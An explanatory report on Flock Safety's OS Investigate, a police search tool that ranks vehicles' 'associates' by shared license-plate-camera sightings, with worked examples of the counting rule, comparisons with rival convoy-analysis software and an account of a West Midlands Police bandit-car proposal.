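# How Flock's OS Investigate Ranks Drivers' "Associates" by Camera Co-occurrence

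## What did WIRED report about Flock's OS Investigate?

OS Investigate is a police search tool that Flock Safety, a surveillance company in Atlanta, is testing with a small group of law enforcement agencies. It combines police files and commercial databases with records from the company's automated license plate readers (ALPRs), cameras that record the plate, place and time of each passing vehicle. WIRED reported in August 2026 that the tool can rank a vehicle's "associates", meaning other vehicles that repeatedly pass the same cameras at about the same time. As reported, the ranking is based on sightings of cars, so "associates" could include cars whose drivers work the same shift as well as those of friends or accomplices.

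### Plate readers, hot lists and stored sightings

Plate readers date from the 1970s. A roadside camera photographs the vehicle and its plate and records the location, date and time. Software then turns the image of the plate into text that a computer can compare with other text. Flock's cameras also capture every passing vehicle's make, color and distinctive features, according to *Clocking Flock*, an August 2026 article in the trade magazine *Security Management*. A sighting is a record of one vehicle at one camera at one time.

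Police use sightings in two ways. One is to check them against a hot list of vehicles they are already looking for, such as stolen cars or cars linked to a missing child. When a passing vehicle matches an entry, the system alerts officers. The match is usually on the plate, though Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* (2025) also allows alerts based on a vehicle's characteristics.

The other way is to search stored sightings. *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026) describes how police in Providence did this after a gunman killed two people at Brown University in December 2025. They had a tip about a gray Nissan with Florida plates, but no name or plate number. They searched 30 days of records from more than 70 Flock cameras and found that the car had passed 14 times since the start of the month. They got the plate number from the images and learned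 from it that the car was a rental. Within a week they had traced the man to a storage unit in New Hampshire.

A system could still send alerts about stolen cars if it deleted every unmatched plate within minutes. A search of past movements works only if the system also keeps sightings of people whom nobody suspected at the time. The associate search depends even more on those sightings, because it returns vehicles whose plates the officer did not enter.

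Flock collects roughly 20 billion plate scans a month, according to a figure it gave The Washington Post, as relayed by the campaign group Young Americans for Liberty. The company told Axios for *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) that it has over 120,000 cameras, which works out to about 5,500 scans per camera per day. DeFlock, a volunteer project that maps plate readers and campaigns against them, puts the number of cameras above 100,000. Counts of the communities covered range from 5,000 to 6,000, across 49 states. Flock started in 2017 and sold first to homeowners' associations. Its customers now include about 7,000 of the country's more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies. Customers can share their records with one another, so a search can extend beyond a city's own cameras. Many cities have left the network, including 165 in the first eight months of 2026 by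 a count in TechSpot (2026), but Flock says that new city contracts have outnumbered losses by about ten to one.

It is hard to say how many of those sightings record the wrong plate. Flock claims that customers flag only nine in a million alerts as inaccurate, a figure that Security Management could not verify. Jon Polly, a security consultant whom the magazine interviewed, doubts it and says Flock's cameras depend heavily on light and weather and read plates poorly at high speed. Even if Flock's figure is right, it covers only alerts, where an officer has a reason to look at the picture and notice a mistake. Most sightings never set off an alert, and an associate search has to count those sightings.

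### Night Shift, the earlier version

Flock had been advertising the tool for a year before WIRED wrote about it. In August 2025 Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, announced an assistant called Night Shift that would work through a detective's searches overnight, and invited agencies to sign up for early access. *Amplified Intelligence* (Langley, 2025) gives the example of an officer who has already noticed that suspects drive stolen goods across the Bay Bridge between San Francisco and Oakland each night. The officer describes the pattern, and the software finds vehicles whose movements fit it, runs further searches and produces a list of leads, which suggest where to investigate but prove nothing by themselves.

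Later that year Langley demonstrated the assistant to police chiefs at a conference in Denver. One of his examples, a series of armored truck robberies, resembled the associate search. Perry reports in *Up close*, an article that Flock sponsored, that an investigator could search every camera in the city for cars tailing the trucks and check police records for prior arrests in under a minute. The search makes sense because robbers who follow a truck will pass the same cameras shortly after it does. If the same search started from a suspect's car instead of a victim's truck, it would look for the suspect's companions.

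Flock's plan to link cars to people was also public. Night Shift ran on Nova, Flock's data analysis platform. 404 Media's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool* drew on leaked audio to describe Nova as a way for police to "jump from LPR to person" (LPR means license plate reader) with the help of data brokers and lookup services. The public did not know which questions Flock had prepared for officers, how little an officer had to know before asking them, or which records the answers would draw on.

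### How WIRED rebuilt the interface

WIRED published its article on 18 or 19 August 2026 (accounts differ). Its reporters, Dhruv Mehrotra and Dell Cameron, worked with an independent security and privacy researcher known by the pseudonym Buchodi. This section describes their findings second-hand, chiefly from The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, Gizmodo's *Flock's New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates* and Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people*. Because all three summarize the same article, their agreement is good evidence of what WIRED wrote but doesn't independently confirm how the tool behaves.

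The reporters and Buchodi built a mock-up of OS Investigate from code served by Flock's login pages, without accessing the live tool. A web application runs partly in the user's browser, so the server has to send the browser the code it needs to draw buttons and forms. Anyone who receives that code can read it.

The files contained the prompts, the search forms and the sequence of steps that Flock intended investigators to follow. They did not show what happens on Flock's servers. According to The Next Web, the underlying instructions that Flock gives the AI model and the checks that its servers apply remained hidden. The interface code also cannot show how many officers have run a given search, what came back, or whether anybody acted on it. It may also include features that Flock has not finished or will drop.

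This limits what some of the findings can establish. Gizmodo relays that the tool asks officers for a reason before a search but does not seem to require any particular length or detail. That is a fair reading of the form, but a server could still reject an empty or meaningless reason after the officer submits it, and the reporters had no way to see whether Flock's does. The browser's half of the software also could not confirm or refute Langley's assurance in Denver that a person can retrace every step the assistant takes.

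TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* also describes a WIRED reconstruction of Flock software that warns officers about AI mistakes, blocks some search terms related to race, ethnicity and religion, and records every query. But TechRadar does not name OS Investigate, and Flock sells several search products, so these safeguards may not be part of the tool that ranks associates.

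### The prompts and the associate search

OS Investigate works partly as a chatbot. An officer types a request in ordinary language or picks one of 69 prewritten prompts, fills in the blanks and edits the wording if needed. *This Flock AI Tool Finds You Without A Name Or Plate* (Kresak, 2026) adds that the code listed 45 functions available to the tool, including ones for plate scans, camera metadata, arrest records, case files and 911 dispatch logs. In systems like this, the language model usually reads the request, chooses which functions to run and writes up the results.

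The press accounts describe these searches in some detail:

| The officer starts with | The tool looks for |
|---|---|
| A license plate | Other vehicles seen near that one |
| A neighborhood, a number of days and a time of day | The vehicles seen there most often, as possible witnesses |
| A pattern of visits to shops | Vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days |
| An arrest history | People arrested more than twice in two years, with their homes mapped and a "workup" on three of them |
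| An area drawn on a map and a physical description | People who fit the description |

By WIRED's count, 19 of the prompts concern patterns, and 14 require no plate, name or physical description. For those 14, the officer enters a place, a period and a behavior, and the tool returns whoever matches. Officers can run the witness prompt without specifying an incident.

The associate search is at the more conventional end of this range because it starts with a plate. The officer enters the plate of a target vehicle, which police will often have a reason to be interested in. Kresak describes the output as a ranking of drivers' "associates" by how often they appear together at the same camera. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group that condemned the tool on 19 August, also lists the flagging of associates among the features WIRED reported (S.T.O.P., 2026). The Next Web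 refers more loosely to vehicles "seen near" a plate, which is probably the same feature.

Requiring a plate to start the search limits which vehicle an officer can target, but not which vehicles the search returns. The officer may well have grounds to suspect the target vehicle, but the others are listed only because a camera recorded them. An officer could also get the first plate from one of the 14 open-ended prompts, such as the one about visits to shops, and then ask for that vehicle's associates. None of the prompts described in the press combines the two steps, but nothing in the reported design seems to prevent it, and every prompt can be edited.

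Chad Marlow, an attorney at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told WIRED he was worried about officers editing the prompts. He said an officer who asks whether there are any criminal patterns will get a different result from one who tells the software to find some, and that unrestricted prompts let police "lead the AI". How far this applies to the associate search depends on how it identifies associates, which WIRED could not see. If a fixed function counts the shared sightings, rewording the request should not change the count, although it might affect the model's summary. If the model decides what counts as an associate, the wording could change the list.

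WIRED also found a filter that removes buses, semi-trucks, trailers and vans that belong to businesses. Gizmodo concludes that searches concentrate on privately owned vehicles. The filter would help in finding associates, because a city bus passes the same cameras all day and would look like an associate of many of the cars on its route. It doesn't remove commuters whose routines are just as fixed.

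Linked records turn this list of vehicles into a list of people. According to The Next Web, OS Investigate can connect sightings with police case files, arrest records, 911 dispatch logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases, and attach names, addresses, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts to a plate. An officer who asks about one car could therefore receive the home address and family members of another driver in whom they had no prior interest. WIRED's reconstruction shows that Flock designed the tool to make this possible, but it doesn't show how often the commercial records correctly identify a car's owner, let alone who was driving it.

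Engadget reports that a serving police officer, who spoke anonymously, was "slightly uncomfortable" with the search for witnesses but thought that police need every tool they can get. Buchodi thought the tool could flag plenty of innocent activity but might still be quite useful to investigators.

### Flock's reply

Flock spokesperson Paris Lewbel told WIRED that OS Investigate is a separate product from the company's license plate readers and helps investigators work across information their agencies can already access. Lewbel said Flock is developing it with a small group of law enforcement partners, and that its capabilities and interface may change before any wider release. Flock did not dispute any of the features WIRED described. It did not immediately respond when the Daily Caller News Foundation, Kresak's outlet, asked for comment later in August.

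Flock's silence on the features is weaker evidence than confirmation would be. But Flock was under heavy public criticism that month over officers who had used its cameras to stalk former partners, and it had announced new safeguards only days before. It therefore had a strong reason to correct a false description of its next product, and it had the reporters' questions. The features are very likely real in the sense that Flock built or planned them, but this doesn't show that they work well.

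The two substantive parts of the reply are less convincing. OS Investigate may be a separate product in Flock's catalog, but the records it uses include plate scans and camera metadata, and without them there would be no associates to rank. Agencies can already reach the raw records, as the reply says, but the tool produces new information by ranking associates. Even with easy access to a month of sightings, nobody at an agency would know that one car often passes a camera shortly after another until a computer compared the two cars' records.

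The reply is also hard to reconcile with what Flock has told the public. In answer to a question about facial recognition, Flock Safety's *Safety Is a Fundamental Right* states that Flock "cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals" and that searches concern vehicle characteristics, not identity. Elsewhere under the same title, Flock makes a narrower claim, that its ALPR product does not identify drivers or passengers. The narrower claim may well be consistent with WIRED's report, since the plate reader photographs a car and different software finds out whose it is. The broader claim is not, because a company whose software can attach a name, a home address and relatives to a plate can identify individuals, whichever product it uses to do so.

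Flock Safety's *Is Flock Mass Surveillance?* (2026) asserts that the company's license plate readers "do not and cannot track vehicles, much less individual people", because each camera takes one image at one moment. Langley made the same argument to a Los Angeles television station, saying that a car drives by and "we take a picture". The argument has some merit. Flock cites an analysis in which its cameras caught a vehicle in only a small fraction of half-hour periods, and coverage that thin cannot follow a car down every street. But 14 dated pictures of one Nissan were enough to help the Providence police find a killer, and Flock is proud of cases like that one. The associate search can work with even less coverage, since it only requires that another car passed some of the same cameras at about the same time, not a record of where a car went between them. Noel Pichardo, a former police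 officer who reviewed the software for WIRED, could not see how anyone could still deny that Flock "literally tracks people".

Police were already using Flock's products to look for people before OS Investigate. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of searches for people by description, including "person on skateboard". Ranking associates instead depends on who repeatedly turns up near whom, which can't be determined from a photograph of a single car.

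The tool still appears to be in testing, with no sign of a general release as of early December 2026. Its only known name change, from Nightshift to OS Investigate, came before WIRED's article. Flock may have changed the software for its test partners since August without announcing it.

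## How does the tool decide that two vehicles are associated?

According to the technology news site Decrypt, which draws on WIRED's report, OS Investigate appears to count a vehicle as an associate if it passed the same cameras as the target vehicle within a two-minute window at least three times and has a confidence score above 0.75. The tool returns up to 20 associates.

Flock's servers may apply further conditions that WIRED could not see, and Flock may have changed the numbers since August. But the rule is specific enough to work through by hand, which shows how much depends on details missing from the reports.

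### The rule in steps

1. The officer enters the target's plate, and the software collects the target's sightings.
2. For each of those sightings, the software finds every other vehicle that passed the same camera within two minutes. Each match is a co-occurrence.
3. It counts the co-occurrences for each of those vehicles and drops any vehicle with fewer than three.
4. It drops any vehicle with a confidence score of 0.75 or less.
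5. It ranks the remaining vehicles and lists no more than 20.

The count in steps 2 and 3 can be written as a formula. For a target T and another vehicle V:

N(V) = the number of T's sightings (c, t) for which V has a sighting (c, s) with |s − t| ≤ 2 minutes

Here c is a camera, t is the time the target passed it, and s is the time V passed it. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap matters, so V may be ahead of the target or behind it. V is an associate if N(V) is at least 3 and its confidence score is above 0.75.

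Step 5 probably ranks vehicles by co-occurrence count, which fits Kresak's description of the output. The list is limited to 20 vehicles, so if only six qualify, all six appear, and the top one may have just three co-occurrences.

### A worked example

Suppose the cameras in a small town recorded 13 relevant sightings, five of the target and eight of three other cars. Each row below is one sighting of the target. The other columns show how many seconds after (+) or before (−) the target each car passed the same camera.

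| Target's sighting | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 8:00, Elm Street | +15 | +50 | none |
| Monday 8:04, bridge | +20 | +100 | none |
| Monday 8:09, station | +15 | none | +90 |
| Tuesday 8:02, Elm Street | none | +90 | none |
| Wednesday 7:59, Elm Street | none | −90 | none |

Every gap in the table is shorter than 120 seconds, so each one counts as a co-occurrence. Car A has three, Car B has four and Car C has one. The threshold of three removes Car C. Leaving the confidence score aside for now, the tool would list Car B first and Car A second.

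Suppose Car A belongs to a friend who followed the target to the station on Monday, and Car B belongs to a stranger who leaves for work at about eight every day. The tool then ranks the stranger as the target's top associate. The cameras and the arithmetic are working correctly, but the count contains no information about why two cars were on the same road.

### What the reports leave open

A "two-minute window" could mean two minutes before and after the target, as in the example, or two minutes in total, with one on each side. The first reading is more natural because other vendors' tools, according to their manuals, measure the gap in both directions from the target, but Flock may do it differently. With one minute on each side, Car B keeps only its first co-occurrence and drops off the list, while Car A stays because it is always within 20 seconds of the target. Software can also divide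 the day into fixed two-minute slots, which are quick to search. Two cars that pass five seconds apart would then fail to match if a slot ended between them.

It is also unclear whether three cameras on one trip count as three co-occurrences. Car A, the friend, passed three cameras with the target in nine minutes on a single morning. If the software counted separate days instead, Car A would have one co-occurrence and Car B, the stranger, would have three, so only the stranger would be listed. If it required three different cameras, only the friend would be listed, because Car B was seen with the target at just two.

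| Way of counting | A | B | C | Listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sighting, two minutes either side | 3 | 4 | 1 | B, then A |
| Every sighting, one minute either side | 3 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Separate days, two minutes either side | 1 | 3 | 1 | B |
| Different cameras, two minutes either side | 3 | 2 | 1 | A |

An older Flock product gives some reason to think that one trip together is enough to associate two vehicles. Flock has sold a convoy search for years, and the ACLU quotes the company's promise that it will "uncover vehicles frequently seen together". *Flock Safety Gives Users Expanded Vehicle Location Abilities*, in Government Technology, gives the example of car thieves who arrive in one car and leave in two. An officer enters the stolen car's plate to find the car that brought them. Those two cars may never travel together again, so a search that required sightings on three separate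 days would miss them. It is unknown whether OS Investigate inherited its rule from the convoy search, but if it did, it probably counts every camera the two cars pass on a trip.

Motorola Solutions' *VehicleManager 8.0 User Guide* (2025) describes a partial solution. For fixed cameras, the user sets a number of seconds before or after the target and a minimum number of passes. For readers mounted on moving vehicles, the user also sets a minimum number of locations and a minimum distance between them. The distance setting stops a cluster of detections in one neighborhood from counting as several locations. One long drive could still count as several, since the cameras along a highway can be miles apart.

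The description also doesn't mention any correction for traffic. A raw count gives a co-occurrence on a crowded commuter road at 8 a.m. the same weight as one on a farm road at 3 a.m., although the second is much less likely to be a coincidence. Longer searches also leave more time for coincidences to accumulate. Three co-occurrences in one day is a fairly demanding requirement, but two neighbors who commute along the same road could reach three in a week without ever having spoken.

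### What "confidence" might mean

The score of 0.75 seems to be the part of the rule that guards against such links, but whether it does depends on what it measures. It could measure at least three things, and which one is unclear from the available descriptions.

**The score may measure confidence in the plate read.** Plate-reading software commonly attaches such a score to each read. If the rule uses this score, the software would ignore doubtful reads and count the rest. That would be useful because a misread plate can put a car somewhere it has never been. Motorola's guide lists characters that its readers often confuse, such as 2, 7 and Z, and describes an option to widen a search to cover them. In its example, the substitutions for the plate ABC123 produce 216 possible plates. Flock Safety's *Not All License Plate Readers are Equal* (2026) acknowledges that plates "are not always reliable".

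A plate read can have a high score and still be matched to the wrong car. Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* includes an account by the driver of a Range Rover with the New Jersey plate 34 10 DTM. Someone had reported a different plate, 34 03 DTM, as stolen. The police entry left out the small middle digits, Flock's reader missed them too, and the system began alerting officers to the Range Rover as "34 DTM". The reader could still have given the five large characters a high score. In an associate search, an error like this could combine the sightings of several cars under one plate and give that plate co-occurrences that no single car had. Even if every read were perfect, the score would not measure whether two cars were traveling together, so Car B in the example would pass as easily as Car A.

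**The share of the target's sightings.** The score could instead be the fraction of the target's sightings at which the other car also appears:

confidence(V) = N(V) ÷ number of T's sightings

Data mining, the search for patterns in large databases, uses "confidence" in this sense. If 80 of every 100 shoppers who buy bread also buy butter, the rule "bread, therefore butter" has a confidence of 0.8. Programs that search for such rules usually require a minimum count as well as a minimum confidence, and Flock's reported rule has both. The resemblance makes this reading plausible, though an engineer could have chosen the same two thresholds for other reasons.

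In the example, Car B would score 4 out of 5, or 0.8, and stay on the list. Car A, the friend's car, would score 3 out of 5, or 0.6, and drop off because the target also went out on Tuesday and Wednesday without the friend.

A share can be very high even when it is based on little data. Suppose the target is a rental car that was recorded only four times in the search period, by four cameras along one road in six minutes. A stranger's car a few lengths behind would pass all four cameras within seconds of it. The stranger's car would have four co-occurrences, which meets the threshold, and a confidence of 4 out of 4, or 100%. So would every other car that stayed in the same stream of traffic for those six minutes.

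The same condition becomes very strict for a target with many sightings. The gray Nissan in the Providence case passed Flock cameras 14 times, so an associate would have needed at least 11 co-occurrences with it. For a target with 200 sightings, the minimum would be 151, which might exclude even a spouse's car. With only a few sightings, the score would filter out hardly any cars, and searches over shorter periods would make this more common. The Next Web reports that Flock is cutting its default retention period, the time it keeps sightings before deletion, to seven days. This protects drivers in other ways, but it also leaves fewer sightings per target, so a stranger's car could more easily meet the condition by chance.

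The fraction also depends on which car the officer starts from. If the cameras saw Car B 100 times that month, a search starting from the target would still score Car B at 0.8, but a search starting from Car B would score the target at only 0.04, because the same four meetings make up 4% of Car B's sightings.

Flock might score the link between two cars by combining several kinds of evidence, such as how close the cars were in time, how many different cameras they shared and how busy those cameras were. Other products already score predictions about vehicles. Motorola's "Locator Score", for example, rates how likely a target is to return to a location. A well-built link score could rank the friend above the stranger, which the raw count cannot do.

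Even then, a score of 0.75 doesn't necessarily mean a 75% chance that the cars were traveling together. That would be true only if about three quarters of the links with that score were real, and Flock could check this only with cases where it knew whether the cars were traveling together. Without such a check, the score might still sort links from weaker to stronger, but it couldn't be read as a probability. It is also possible that the language model produces the score when it writes up the results, in which case the same two cars might score differently on another day.

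An officer who sees "0.8" beside a plate will probably take it to mean an 80% chance that the link is genuine. Only the third possibility could justify that reading, and it would have to be tested first.

### How the settings compare with older software

Counting shared sightings is a much older practice than OS Investigate, and the manuals for rival products explain it in more detail. The clearest, i2 Group's *Convoy Analysis*, documents a function of i2 iBase, a database program for investigators. The analyst enters one or more target plates, a range of dates, a time window and a minimum number of co-occurrences. The window is 10 seconds either side of the target by default and can go up to five minutes. The minimum can be from 1 to 10,000. The software sorts the other vehicles by number of co-occurrences and shows all of them or as many as the analyst asks for.

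Genetec's *AutoVu ALPR Analysis Reports Plugin Guide* (2025) describes a similar report for finding a vehicle's "cohort". Its example uses the same three-detection threshold as Flock, but each detection has to fall within a 30-second window.

| Software | Time window | Minimum count | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS Investigate, as reported | 2 minutes | 3 | Up to 20, probably by count |
| i2 Group | 10 seconds either side by default, up to 5 minutes | 1 to 10,000, chosen by the analyst | All or a chosen number, by count |
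| Genetec | 30 seconds in its example | 3 in its example | Vehicles that meet the chosen frequency |
| Motorola Solutions, fixed cameras | Chosen by the user, in seconds | Chosen by the user | "Possible associations" |

At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 150 yards in 10 seconds and a mile in two minutes. So i2's 10-second default finds cars that the target's driver could probably see, while Flock's reported window, if it means two minutes either side, includes everything from a mile ahead to a mile behind. On a road with steady traffic, that is 12 times as many vehicles at each camera. The wider window can catch companions separated by red lights, or a careful accomplice who may hang back, but it also includes many more strangers.

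The sample results in i2's manual show how much the choice of time window can change the list. A car with the plate MJ75 LRV passes the same camera as the target five times, with gaps of 1, 3, 30, 49 and 60 seconds. At the default setting, only two of the five would count, so the car would fall below a threshold of three. Another car, with gaps of 20 and 41 seconds, would have no matches. All the matches in the sample come from a single camera, so repeated matches at one location are enough for i2's software to list a car.

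The manual advises analysts who get no results, or too many, to change the parameters. An analyst who keeps widening the window or lowering the minimum will eventually find a companion for almost any car on a busy road, and the final list will not show how many attempts came before it. OS Investigate avoids this problem if its window and threshold are fixed, but if they are only defaults in a prompt that officers can edit, repeated attempts become even easier.

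Anyone who reads a list of associates needs to know which settings produced it. Motorola's associate report includes the criteria the software used to link each vehicle. i2's software lets the analyst open the two records behind each co-occurrence and check their times. From those times, a supervisor could see that Car A's three co-occurrences all came from one Monday morning, which a rank and a confidence score would not show.

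### From links to networks

Each associate has associates too, so the searches form a network if an analyst draws every vehicle as a point and every link as a line. Cars one line from the target are its direct associates, and cars two lines away are second-degree links, or associates of associates.

Convoy analysis software makes such a network easy to build. In i2's sample, two of the cars listed beside the first target are targets themselves, each with its own page of co-occurring vehicles. The program also reads target plates from a text file, so an analyst could save the results of one search and use them to start the next. Flock's reported rule only links a target to its associates, but an officer could find the associates of those associates by entering each plate in turn.

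The number of vehicles grows quickly because each step multiplies the last. Suppose every search returns the full 20 associates, including the car that led to the search. Each of the target's 20 associates can lead to as many as 19 new cars, or 380 in total. Each of those 380 can lead to 19 more, or 7,220. Three steps from one plate could therefore reach 7,620 vehicles. With only five associates per car, the three steps would add at most 5, 20 and 80.

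These are upper limits because real groups overlap. Three friends who drive to work together, for example, appear on one another's lists and add nobody new. False links are less likely to stay within a group, because a stranger who shares a stretch of road with the target has a separate family, workplace and circle of friends. Each false link can lead into a part of town that has no connection with the case.

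Errors also accumulate along the chain. If half of all links are real and mistakes are independent, only a quarter of two-step chains have two real links. Even a chain of real links can mean very little, because a second-degree car may never have passed a camera near the target. In the example, a search on Car B might bring up the car of a colleague who shares B's evening drive home. That colleague would be two steps from a suspect, through a stranger, without ever having been on the same road as the suspect.

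Some vehicles connect far more of the network than others, so Flock's filter for buses and business vans matters even more here than in a single search. But a filter that looks for commercial vehicles would probably miss the many people who deliver meals or carry passengers in their own unmarked cars. *Search Types*, a guide from Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects records of Flock searches, warns that the existing convoy search can already draw in people who are not under investigation because they "happen to travel similar routes". A driver who spends all day on the busiest routes in town could link hundreds of such people to one another.

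## Why do police search for vehicles that travel together?

Police search for vehicles that travel together because some crimes involve two cars. When thieves arrive in one car and leave in two, as in Flock's example, camera sightings of the stolen car may lead police to the thieves' own car and its owner.

### From a stolen car to the thieves

The fullest public account of this reasoning is the *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* published by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, the elected official who oversees West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, England. In the note, the force asked its ethics advisers in 2021 to consider a search for "bandit cars", its term for the vehicles that car thieves use to get to and from their crimes.

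According to the note, organized thieves ship a stolen car abroad, break it up for parts or clone it by giving it the identity of a genuine vehicle. In each case they probably drive it to an agreed place first. A second car, the bandit car, goes with it and takes the thieves home. The bandit car is usually their own legitimate vehicle, so its plate can lead police to them, while the stolen car's plate leads only to the victim.

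Police can start this search without a witness or a suspect. The victim's report gives them the plate and a rough time and place, and any camera the car passed soon after the theft probably recorded it with a thief driving. If the theft happened at night, there may be few other cars nearby.

The bandit car's journey home can also help police find the stolen car. Suppose the bandit car passes a camera with the stolen car at 2:00 a.m. and passes it again alone, in the opposite direction, at 3:00 a.m. If the thieves spent 20 minutes at their destination, the bandit car was driving for the other 40, so the destination is about 20 minutes' drive beyond the camera.

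The method fails if the thieves change the stolen car's plates before they reach a camera, or if the two cars take different routes. But it can point to people police had no other way of finding, and detectives could not easily do the same work by hand. The briefing note adds that the method is much less intrusive than having officers follow suspects in person. That comparison holds for a suspect officers would otherwise have followed, but it leaves out the other drivers whose records the software has to search.

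### Earlier products

Companies were selling this kind of search well before OS Investigate. Motorola Solutions' *Vigilant PlateSearch fact sheet* (2020) advertises two versions. "Associate Analysis" searches for vehicles seen together, to help police check a possible accomplice or getaway car in a string of car thefts. "Convoy Analysis" searches for vehicles traveling together to transport drugs. i2 Group also suggests using its software to find cars that travel with stolen vehicles and to detect "compromised covert operations", presumably by checking whether someone has been following an undercover officer's car.

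Flock added convoy analysis in 2021 as part of Advanced Search, a software package that cost police agencies $2,500 to $5,000 a year, depending on how many Flock cameras they had. Langley told Government Technology that the aim was "to allow you to build stronger cases with less evidence". He presumably meant less evidence at the start of an investigation, but a search that produces a list of names from very little evidence can also make a case look stronger than it is.

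By 2025, Flock offered the search under the names "Linked Vehicles" and "Convoy Search". Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, objected that such tools use the camera network to generate suspicion, whereas police had previously used it to investigate existing suspicions. Flock Safety's *Enhanced LPR*, a sales page for a later software upgrade, recommends Convoy Search for finding accomplices and investigating trafficking and organized retail crime.

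OS Investigate lets officers ask in ordinary language for vehicles that travel together, and The Next Web reports that it can attach identity records to the results. Officers could then skip looking up each owner separately, as they must when a search returns only vehicles, but they could also lose a chance to consider whether a few shared sightings justify the lookup.

### The West Midlands proposal

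*ANPR Convoy Analysis*, a West Midlands Police project plan, reported more than 10,000 vehicle thefts a year in the force's area. Police recovered around 10% of the vehicles, compared with over 40% nationally. The plan suggested that organized groups might therefore be behind a larger share of thefts there than elsewhere. The force also had 900 million plate reads a year, far more than its analysts could search by hand.

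The force's partners were Transtekniq, a private company, and the University of Kent. They proposed to search 12 months of past reads and crime reports as follows:

1. Take one theft and find the cameras that the stolen car passed afterwards.
2. List every vehicle that passed the same cameras within about 15 minutes before or after it. The briefing note calls this list the stolen car's "fingerprint".
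3. Make a similar list for each of the other thefts.
4. Compare the lists and pick out the cars that appear on two or more. The more lists a car is on, the more likely it is to be a bandit car.
5. Give the results to the police to investigate.

The software would also look for cloned plates by finding any plate that two distant cameras recorded too close together in time for one car to have made the journey.

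A window of 15 minutes on either side is far wider than the two minutes reported for OS Investigate, so each list would include many strangers. Comparing the lists from different thefts was supposed to remove them, since an innocent driver who was near one stolen car would probably not be near the next.

The partners had little evidence that this would work. Researchers had demonstrated the technique in 2011 with model data, but nobody had tried it on real vehicle crime. In the trial, police would judge whether knowing about each suspicious convoy at the time would have helped them. If the trial succeeded, the partners wanted to move on to policing vehicle crime in real time.

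The briefing note said nobody could know how many false positives there would be until the project was complete. It argued that a car linked to a series of thefts was a strong lead if no other car had the same pattern, and that police would be justified in following it up whether or not doing so solved a crime. It acknowledged that police might stop or question some owners because of these links, and called coincidence "unlikely" but "not impossible".

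The published note seems to contain text left over from editing. It immediately follows the warning about stops with a second answer, that the question does not apply because the tool makes no predictions. The warning is the better answer, because a mistaken stop is just as bad for the driver when the software only describes the past.

The note also claimed that the search would not interfere with drivers' privacy at all unless it picked out their cars as bandits or clones. Even if a computer's comparison of plates does not intrude on anyone, that exception includes every innocent driver whose car the search picks out by mistake. The note did not estimate how many there would be.

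### What the ethics committee advised

Chief Inspector Richard Evans presented the proposal to the ethics committee on 3 November 2021, with help from Bikal, a second company involved in the project. According to the minutes in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee*, one member raised the risk of "collateral intrusion", meaning that the software might mistake innocent behavior for crime and intrude on people's lives. Evans replied that the algorithm used only car details and would improve as police compared its results with their data on stolen cars.

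Another member asked what would happen if the software kept making the same mistake about a certain type of car, so that police repeatedly stopped the same people. Evans answered that the force would process the plate data with or without this project, that the results would stay largely within the force, and that the extra processing was tiny.

These replies concern how the force would handle the data, but the members were asking what would happen to drivers. Feedback could reduce errors only if police found out which links were wrong. A stop that turns up nothing may not show that a link was wrong, because a real accomplice could also have nothing incriminating in the car that day. Evans said a later version might let officers intervene while a crime was in progress. That would have increased the risk of acting on a wrong link, because officers would have had less time to check it.

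The committee chose "Outcome E", meaning it needed more information before it could advise. It asked why the project needed machine learning, what the outside company could offer that the force could not do itself, and why the arrangement should bypass normal procurement. It noted that Transtekniq was a dormant company. It also suggested that the partners discuss other models with the force's own data laboratory, after which the committee could consider accuracy and collateral intrusion further.

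So the committee neither approved nor rejected the search. It could not have blocked the search, because it only advises, and the chief constable or the commissioner decides whether a project goes ahead (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024, *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*). Oswald chairs the committee.

The project seems to have stalled after that. The committee planned a follow-up meeting, but the minutes of its next two published meetings, the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *2022 03 02 EC Minutes and Advice* (2022) and *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 06.07.22* (2022), do not mention the proposal. The commissioner's list of committee documents runs to February 2023 but includes Bikal's papers only under November 2021. In February 2023 the committee received a final report called "Theft of Motor Vehicle", which may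 have been the force's own alternative. The partners had promised a technical document at the end of the experiment but do not appear to have published one, and the force may never have run the trial.

### Several crimes or one car

The West Midlands search and the associate search in OS Investigate both count cars that pass the same cameras. The West Midlands software would have compared each car with a series of known crimes, and police would have taken an interest in a car only if it turned up near several vehicles stolen from different people at different times. The associate search, by contrast, counts shared sightings whether or not anyone was committing a crime at the time.

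Other products also start from a series of crimes. Motorola Solutions sells a "common plate analysis" that looks for a vehicle seen at the locations of several burglaries. Flock's version is Multi-Geo Search. An officer enters the times and places of several incidents and gets the vehicles that appear at more than one of them.

| Search | Starts from | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Motorola's common plate analysis, Flock's Multi-Geo Search | Several crime scenes | Cars seen at more than one |
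| West Midlands proposal | Several stolen cars, after each theft | Cars seen near more than one |
| OS Investigate's associate search, as reported | One plate | Cars seen near it at least three times |

Searching from a series of crimes gives better evidence than searching from a target's car, because an uninvolved driver has little reason to be near all of the crimes. A target's neighbor often drives near the target's car for ordinary reasons, so more sightings of the two cars may only confirm that their drivers live on the same street.

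This advantage depends on how many crimes the software compares. *National ANPR Service* (2025), a data protection assessment by the UK police, says that about 14,000 cameras send over 100 million reads a day to the national system, or roughly 150 reads per camera in an average half hour. If each stolen car in the West Midlands passed one camera, its list would have about 150 entries, and 10,000 thefts would produce 1.5 million entries. Since the force collected 900 million reads a year, about one read in 600 would be on a list.

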